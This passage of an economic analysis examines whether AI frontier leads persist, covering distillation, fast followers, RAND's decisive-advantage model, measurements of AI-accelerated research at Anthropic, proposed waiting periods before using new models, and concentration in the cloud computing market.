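| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
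|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25 per cent it would get by guessing. Ordinary training would have needed several times as much computing to reach the GPQA result and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the MATH result, so the saving from distillation depends heavily on the test.

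Results across several tests suggest a smaller gain from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, but people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini scored 4.4 points lower on the ECI, a gap equal to about four months of frontier progress.

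Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it, and stresses that the evidence is patchy. The measured lags support that conclusion, but they can't show how much of the followers' efficiency comes from distillation and how much from copying ideas.

### Does fast following prevent a monopoly?

Goldstein and Salib argue that no developer can charge monopoly prices for long, because others soon offer the same capabilities for much less. Catching up is cheap, they say, because the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling, and because capability rises so slowly with compute that a developer can save most of the cost by accepting a slightly worse model. They compare AI to a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months, so that a competitor could build a second line a few years later for a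 fraction of the price.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported training the much better V3 for just over $5 million. Critics replied that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out its research too, and that now the research exists, anyone can build a model like V3 for about $5 million.

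That answer works for a developer that wants to match V3 and stop there. To stay six months behind a moving frontier, a developer must build a new model every few months and run new experiments for each one. Falling costs alone don't make this cheap. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $600 million in six months, and a tenfold saving takes more than two years. DeepSeek had 21 months after GPT-4, over which the same rate would have cut $100 million to about $16 million. The rest of the saving must have come from better methods, other developers' ideas or counting fewer of the costs.

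Whether a follower six months behind restrains the leader's prices depends on the task. Suppose the leader's model saves a customer $10 on a piece of work, while the follower's model saves $7 and costs $1. The customer comes out $6 ahead with the follower's model, so the leader can charge up to $4. Once the follower's next model also saves $10 and still costs $1, the leader has to cut its price to $1. In this simple case, the leader can charge more than the follower only for work its model does better.

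Real prices haven't converged like this. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A customer who knew in advance which tasks the cheaper model could handle would save up to 98 per cent, but customers usually don't know, and a failed attempt may cost more than the tokens. Anthropic's gross margin rose to 85 per cent while open-weight models were a few months behind, so those models can't have limited its prices much. The shortage of compute probably helped keep its prices high.

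Pressure on prices at the top came from another leading developer. When Fable 5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, businesses bought less than half as many tokens of it. Goldstein and Salib's price example also involves a leader, but it compares two of that company's own models. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, then $1.25 for the stronger GPT-5. Competitors may have forced that cut, but the prices alone don't show it.

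Fast following could even reduce the number of developers at the frontier, because cheap copies reduce what a frontier developer earns from each model without reducing what it spends to build the next one. With Amodei's figures of $450 billion in revenue and $50 billion in development costs, the Cournot formula leaves room for three firms. If customers moved half their spending to cheap followers as soon as a model was six months old, the leaders would share $225 billion, and the formula would leave room for two. Goldstein and Salib argue, following the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, that innovation is strongest when firms face enough competition to push them but not so much that they can't profit. They think a market with about four leaders and followers close behind may be near that point.

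Under the six-month definition, a developer that is always five months behind the best model counts as a frontier developer and one that is always seven months behind doesn't, though customers would hardly notice the difference. Moonshot was within the limit on the ECI when it released Kimi K3, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was just outside it on CAISI's tests. Goldstein and Salib's typical follower, six months behind, is exactly at the limit. A two-developer frontier could therefore exist while several cheap followers kept the price of older abilities low, and it could end because one of them gained two months.

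### Withheld models

Followers may be further behind than public releases suggest. Nathan Lambert argues in *GLM-5.3*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better models internally than Z.ai and Moonshot do. American developers often test a model for months before release, and Chinese developers use that time to keep improving theirs. Lambert thinks this is probably the largest reason why Chinese models appear to keep up. The delay has done the American companies little harm so far, because demand for their models has stayed enormous. Lambert adds that if improving models came to depend on user feedback, faster releases could help the Chinese developers.

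Keeping a model from the public also prevents rivals from training on its outputs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and warns that similarly capable models have now arrived. Withholding the model gained only months. This wasn't a clean test of whether rivals need access to a model's outputs to catch up, though, because in June, two months before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

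Followers can restrict their models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after R1. If the strongest followers stopped publishing their weights, customers could not run the new models themselves or choose among competing hosts, and the followers would put less pressure on prices.

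### The dispute over distillation

Leaders can also try to stop followers from copying the models they do release. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, though about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. In June 2026 researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GPT-5.5 is the more plausible source, because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 less than three weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, which left little time to copy it.

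In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

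The measurements fit the second view somewhat better. Training on another model's answers can't replace reinforcement learning at scale, which Chinese developers have to run themselves. Moonshot also made Kimi K3 almost twice as large as DeepSeek V4, so it didn't rely on copying alone. scaling01 notes that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn of 2025, and lists distillation as one possible cause. But there are other possible causes, since catching up is easier than leading and the Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber skills. If the public versions of American models refused to write attacks, a model trained on their answers would have few examples of them in its training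 data.

The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much an effective ban on distillation would lengthen the lag. If distillation makes a follower three times as efficient and G is 10, losing it would add 5.7 months. Kimi K3 would have been ten or eleven months behind instead of four or five, well outside the frontier. If distillation only doubles efficiency, losing it would add 3.6 months, which would still have put Kimi K3 outside the frontier. Both figures assume that followers would lose the whole benefit. They could still train on one another's open models and on outputs they had already collected, so the added lag would probably be smaller at first and grow as those models aged.

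## Could AI that speeds up AI research make a lead permanent?

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders largely by learning from them. That could change as AI models do more of the research, because the developer with the best model would then also have the best research assistant. The process runs in a loop:

1. A developer trains a model that is good at programming and at running experiments.
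2. Its researchers use the model to test more ideas, or better ones, in the same time.
3. The next model arrives sooner or improves by more.
4. That model speeds up the research again.

Research feedback is the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its extreme form, recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and train its own successor without human help. Followers have AI models too, so feedback speeds up everyone to some degree. It widens a lead only if the leader gains more from its better model than followers gain from their own models and from copying.

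### When does a gap keep growing?

Let x be the gap in capability between a leader and a follower. Suppose that feedback widens the gap at a rate f, since a larger lead gives the leader a larger advantage in research speed. Diffusion, meaning the spread of ideas, staff and model outputs to the follower, closes it at a rate d. The gap then changes as

dx/dt = (f − d)x

and after t years it is e^((f − d)t) times its original size. If f − d is 0.5 a year, the gap doubles in about 1.4 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.5). A gap of 8 points on the ECI would become 16 after 1.4 years and 32 after 2.8. If f − d is −0.5, the gap halves every 1.4 years.

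Real gaps have done neither, probably because the leaders also have a lasting advantage in compute. If that advantage adds a constant p points a year to the gap, then dx/dt = p + (f − d)x, and the gap settles at p/(d − f) as long as d is larger than f. With p at 8 and d − f at 1, it settles at 8 points, the average gap Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026. If stronger feedback then cut d − f to 0.5, the gap would settle at 16 points, almost 14 months of progress at the ECI's recent trend. The follower would stay outside the six-month limit even though diffusion was still stronger than feedback. Nobody has measured p or d − f, so these values are only illustrations.

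The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose new AI tools double the leader's research speed, and four months later similar tools double the follower's. The follower is still four months behind, but the capability gap has doubled because the leader now makes twice as much progress in four months. Customers would notice the wider gap, so the leader could charge more and earn a larger share of revenue, but the number of frontier developers wouldn't change. The lag grows only if the follower gains less from each generation of tools than the leader did, for example because it has too few chips to run as many agents.

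### RAND's model

Tobias Sytsma built a much fuller model for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. It describes two economic blocs, such as countries or alliances, and asks when an early lead in AI keeps widening until the follower can no longer contest it. The model tracks three main gaps between the blocs, each the logarithm of a ratio. T is the gap in the quality of their AI, D the gap in how much work they use AI for, and H the gap in hardware capacity. The leader begins with a temporary advantage in all three. Once that has faded, the gaps change as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

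- dT/dt = aT + β × (the smaller of D and H)
- dD/dt = ρT − bD − τ × (D − H, if D is larger than H)
- dH/dt = μY − cH

The first term, a, is the f − d of the simple equation. Y is the gap in income, equal to 0.3K + 0.7(T + D), where K is the gap in ordinary capital such as factories and H replaces D when hardware is short. Sytsma drew the other values at random from wide ranges:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
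|---|---|---|
| a | How fast a gap in AI quality feeds itself (positive) or fades (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 a year |
| b | How fast a gap in AI use fades | 0.09 to 0.36 a year |
| c | How fast a gap in hardware fades | 0.10 to 0.37 a year |
| β | How much wider use improves the AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
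| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Output of an AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 times |
| Starting advantages | Yearly growth of each gap during the head start | 0 to 1 |
| Head start | How long the starting advantages last at full strength | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

Two questions divide the model into four cases: whether hardware limits the use of AI, and whether investment responds quickly to differences in productivity.

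| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Case 1: the gap widens if βρ > −ab | Case 2: the gap widens if βμ > −a(c − μ) |
| Slow investment | Case 3: same condition as case 1, but incomes diverge more slowly | Case 4: no simple condition, because delays in investment interact with the hardware shortage |

A lead can become decisive in three ways, the first of which is research feedback. If a is positive, the gap in quality adds to its own growth, and this effect is enough to widen the gap in every case within RAND's ranges.

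The second route is learning from deployment, a national version of the data loop. It can work even if a is negative. If gaps in quality and use both fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, −ab is 0.04, so the gap widens when β and ρ are both above 0.2.

In the third route, reinvestment, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses more AI, learns from it and earns still more. This needs heavy spending. With a at −0.2 and c at 0.2, if μ is 0.1, meaning about 10 per cent of GDP goes into AI infrastructure, β must exceed 0.2. If μ is only 0.02, β must exceed 1.8, far above RAND's maximum.

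Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The gap between leader and follower was on a widening path in about 79 per cent of the simulations, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half. The share reaching 100-fold ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but hardly changed how often the gap widened. In simulations where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

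Research feedback (a positive a) accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, reinvestment for 80 and learning from deployment for two. Deployment rarely produced such a gap alone because growing use of AI soon ran into hardware limits. According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with research feedback and 14.5 years without it.

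The headline result depends heavily on the range chosen for a, so these shares aren't probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gave about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs a positive value at the start. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest.

Sytsma calculated the top of that range using Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, taking a value of four. Software currently improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year. If half of this progress matters for quality and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, a is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.5. This assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If rivals did so a few months later, the leader would probably keep much less than a quarter of the speed-up.

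Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times larger. "Denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research, and "containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of extreme outcomes that each response prevented.

| Response | Strength | With research feedback | Without research feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
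| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Starting denial earlier helped more than making it stronger. With research feedback, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if the follower began early, but that share fell quickly as the income gap grew.

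All of this concerns economies and applies only loosely to companies. A follower country has to pay for hardware out of its own income, but investors can cover a company's losses, as they have OpenAI's. Companies also rent compute from one another. Ideas seem to spread faster between companies, too. At RAND's fastest rate, a gap between countries halves in 2.3 years, while several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI. But no country could reinvest as heavily as an AI company. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so reinvestment may be a stronger route to a lasting lead for companies than for countries.

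The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which today's AI can't. In a variant where AI still needs human workers alongside it, using more AI adds less to income. A decisive lead is still possible in that variant, but it would probably develop at a different pace.

### Code output and research progress

AI already writes most of the code at some leading developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more lines don't mean better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos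 Preview as without any AI. Anthropic considers that estimate somewhat high too.

AI speeds up research less than it speeds up coding, because coding is only part of research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

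Much of the remaining work is judgement about what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a next step. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude's judgement seems to be improving, but it is still much less reliable than a researcher's when the researcher is on the right track.

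According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at API prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

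In October, Epoch AI found that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month. This can't last long, because twelve more doublings would take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day. Spending also measures how much AI the researchers use, not what they discover with it.

### How much faster is research going?

A controlled trial would be the best way to find out how much AI speeds up work, but such trials have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explained why its trial with software developers was no longer reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

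METR then spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

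The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the tests cover tasks with clear answers and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model believed they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

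METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, but whether research feedback widens a lead depends on how Anthropic compares with its rivals. The evidence on that comparison points to a smaller effect. The best ECI score from any developer rose from about 155 in December 2025 to about 174 in November 2026, roughly 1.5 times as fast as the earlier trend, and some of that rise came from recalculated scores. If Anthropic sped up more than the field, part of its gain was probably catching up with OpenAI, which had led for most of 2025. The two companies were level after a year of this faster progress.

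The gap between developers could be larger than their released models suggest. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic trained between July and October but had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that public models alone can still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Nobody has published comparable data for OpenAI's or Google's internal models, so outsiders can't tell whose internal models are ahead.

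### What could limit the feedback?

Compute is the most obvious limit, because experiments already use far more of it than final training runs do. A researcher whose AI can write an experiment in a minute still has to wait for chips to run it. OpenAI reports that it ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its compute had also grown a lot. It expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

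If compute is the limit, faster research would shorten followers' lag behind the leader. If AI made everyone's methods improve twice as fast, by 7.8-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, yearly growth in effective compute (G in the lag formula) would rise from about 10-fold to 28-fold. A developer with a third of the leader's effective compute would then be four months behind instead of nearly six.

AI can also make experiments run faster. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these gains don't translate into equally large speed-ups in real-world training. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months,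 but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Diminishing returns could also end the feedback. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, f falls as models get better. Suppose f − d stays at 0.5 for two years and then falls to −0.5. The gap grows 2.7-fold in the first two years and returns to its original size over the next two. In RAND's model, the gap would also be large but finite, instead of growing endlessly, if the follower caught up faster as the gap widened. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to level off because none of its measurements have done so yet. That is weak evidence about the 2030s, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to level off.

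Followers may also be able to use the leader's own models for their research. Suppose a leader uses each model to help build the next one and releases the third. A follower can buy access to the third and use it to build a fourth, without paying to develop the first two. If 500 researchers each used $600 of agent computing a day, the bill for 250 working days would be $75 million, a small sum for a company near the frontier.

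The leader can prevent this by keeping its best models for itself or limiting how much outsiders can use them. A follower with few chips of its own would then have to do its research with weaker models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the American developers. Following here includes copying methods and buying the same training environments, as well as distillation.

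Leaders can also keep their research methods secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's study by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. In the simple equation, secrecy lowers d, so a leader could make its lead last longer without any increase in f. But a leader that withheld its best models would also lose sales.

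### The rivals in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, AI assistants have made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would be without them, and faster than its competitors'. In mid-2026, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute.

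The scenario was close on China, since the best Chinese models trailed by four to eight months on most broad tests in 2026. It was also roughly right about the speed-up. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, but that estimate covers all progress on benchmarks, including gains from more compute, while the scenario's 50 per cent covers only better methods.

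The scenario has been less accurate about American rivals, since AI that speeds up AI research hasn't yet given any one developer a clear lead.

Even in the scenario, OpenBrain can't keep all of its advantage. When competitors' public models match its old one, it releases the new one, which is good at AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues also warn that if China stole that model's weights, it could speed up its own research by nearly 50 per cent. One theft would give a follower most of what the leader had gained by using AI to speed up its research, at least until the next model.

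### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

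*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of the waiting rule with a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately uses the latest version of that model to estimate how long the rule would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Both analyses assume that the rule applies to every new AI model throughout the period of rapid progress.

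| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

Lifland estimated that the six-week pre-training delay had an effect of only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated it. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. Something similar happened in August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models. The computing used by those models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85 per cent of the drop.

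Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin and Anthropic will decide when it is ready. Its October S-1 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short to make anyone safer.

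The two-week delay is longer than the eight days between Anthropic's and OpenAI's November releases, so the rule could keep Anthropic from being first. But two weeks is far too short for Anthropic to fall behind the frontier.

Gould and Bostock's result also gives a rough idea of how much feedback magnifies the delay when a developer is slow to use its own models. Waiting 60 days to use each new model adds up to a 126-day delay by the time superintelligence arrives. If the same holds for a follower that gets each new research tool two months after the leader, its lag would roughly double, to about four months. It would still count as a frontier developer, but a four-month lag could be a much more serious disadvantage behind a leader with superintelligence than behind today's best model.

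## What happened to the number of firms in cloud computing and other costly industries?

Amodei compared AI with cloud computing, the business of renting out computers and software over the internet, when he predicted "three, maybe four" frontier developers. In the interview with Patel, he said that network effects like Facebook's tend to produce a monopoly, while very high entry costs, which he sees in both cloud and AI, produce a small group of firms. He argued that a newcomer has to find something like $100 billion, match the incumbents' skills, and then accept lower margins than they earn today, because its arrival pushes prices down.

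### Cloud market shares since 2016

Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimates each provider's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure. That spending covers rented computing power and storage, tools for building software on them, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. The last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares, which is the lowest possible HHI.

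| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | HHI from these three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2016 | 31% | 11% | about 5% | 1,110 |
| Q2 2017 | 34% | 11% | 5% | 1,300 |
| Q3 2021 | 33% | 20% | 10% | 1,590 |
| Q4 2022 | about 33% | 23% | 11% | 1,740 |
| Q3 2024 | 31% | 20% | 13% | 1,530 |
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,290 |

Amazon is still the largest cloud provider, but its lead over Microsoft has shrunk from 23 percentage points in mid-2017 to 7 nine years later. In 2017, it looked as if one firm might take the market. Amazon had three times the share of its nearest competitor, and Synergy Research Group's *The Leading Cloud Providers Continue to Run Away with the Market* (2017) noted that Amazon was still growing faster than the market as a whole.

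Microsoft and Google at first gained market share from smaller companies. IBM, which was ahead of Google in 2017 with 8 per cent of the market, now has about 1 per cent. Microsoft's share had reached 20 per cent by 2021, according to Synergy Research Group's *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021). A year later, Amazon's share was still in its usual range of 32 to 34 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Spending Growth Rate Slows But Q4 Still Up By $10 Billion* (2023). Amazon has lost share only since 2022, and its cloud sales are still growing quickly. They rose by 39 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but the market grew by 55 per cent, to $168 billion, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

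Part of Microsoft's drop from 23 to 20 per cent occurred because analysts moved some of its sales into a different category in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024). For 2016, Ramel's *Microsoft No. 2 Behind Amazon in Cloud Market Share* (2016) gives Google 8 per cent and IBM 5. Ramel probably swapped the two figures, because Synergy Research Group's *Amazon Leads; Microsoft, IBM & Google Chase; Others Trail* (2016) put Google at only a sixth of Amazon's size.

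The full HHI for the third quarter of 2026 also includes smaller firms. Haranas lists Oracle and Alibaba with 4 per cent of the market each, SpaceX with 3, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce with 2 each, and twelve companies with about 1 each. Adding the squares of their shares brings the HHI to about 1,360, or 7.4 effective firms. The remaining tenth of the market belongs to companies too small to add more than a few points.

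In 2017 Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google alone had an HHI of about 1,370, so by this measure cloud is no more concentrated than it was nine years ago. But Amazon accounted for 85 per cent of the 2017 figure and accounts for half of today's. The market has gone from one dominant firm with weak rivals to three large firms of fairly similar size.

The number of large firms also depends on how analysts define the market. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated raw computing and storage as one market and the tools for building software on them as another, both within the UK and the European Economic Area. For computing and storage, the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) gives Amazon and Microsoft 30 to 40 per cent each in 2024 and Google 5 to 10 per cent. Those ranges imply an HHI of roughly 1,800 to 3,300, or between three and five and a half effective firms.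 On this narrower definition, two of Amodei's three cloud companies are large and the third is much smaller.

### Why cloud still has three large firms

Cloud providers have to build data centres and networks before they can sell anything, and they cannot recover most of that money. The CMA found that larger providers also have lower average costs. In Synergy Research Group's *Big Four Still Dominate in Q1 as Cloud Market Growth Exceeds 50%* (2016), chief analyst John Dinsdale said that most of the market demanded "huge scale, a broad footprint, very deep pockets". As the market grew, the largest operators, a group of 24 companies, increased their share from 47 per cent in 2012 to 68 per cent in 2016, according to Synergy's *Hyperscale Operators Continue Ramping Up Share of Cloud Markets* (2017).

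Scale explains why small providers lost share. Amazon still did not take the whole market, partly because Microsoft and Google could both afford to lose money while they grew. Google's cloud business lost $5.6 billion in 2020 and made its first quarterly profit in early 2023. Google covered the losses with profits from its search engine. Microsoft already sold Windows and Office to most large companies. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers, which makes the software cheaper to run on Microsoft's cloud.

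The CMA found that less than 1 per cent of cloud customers change provider each year. Each provider designs its services differently, so customers have to rebuild software and retrain staff to move. Providers also charged egress fees for moving data out. At a typical list price of 8 cents a gigabyte, taking out 100 terabytes costs $8,000, about as much as storing it for three and a half months. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, but they usually spend most of their cloud budget with one.

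These barriers protect the second and third firms as well as the first. Amazon could not easily win over a company that had built its systems on Microsoft's cloud, so all three firms kept their customers and competed mainly for new ones. The market doubled every few years, which brought in many new customers.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and the CMA expected the concentration to last. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so prices 5 per cent too high would cost them about £500 million a year. The CMA cleared discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount and free credits for new customers. It also thought AI had not yet changed competition in cloud much.

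The CMA's investigators wanted to consider AWS and Microsoft for strategic market status, which would let the regulator impose specific rules on them. On 31 March 2026 the regulator accepted voluntary commitments instead (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* defends informal measures as faster but leaves formal ones available. By October both companies had dropped the fees for moving data to another provider and had connected their data centres directly to Google's, but the CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). If few customers move even without the fees, the cost of rebuilding software was probably the main barrier.

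AI has since brought new competitors into cloud. AI accounts for about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported that the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2025. It fell back to 61 per cent in 2026. SpaceX launched its cloud business this year and is already sixth. Its entry is close to the case Amodei thought unlikely, in which somebody arrives with a huge sum of money and the skill to use it.

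SpaceX offers a narrower service than Amazon, though. It rents computing power to a few AI developers, who need chips but not the hundreds of other services that Amazon sells. Dinsdale expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and predicts consolidation. The cloud market therefore supports Amodei's guess of three or four large firms, but its history since 2025 is weaker evidence that high entry costs keep outsiders away when a market is growing this fast.

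### Chipmaking and aircraft

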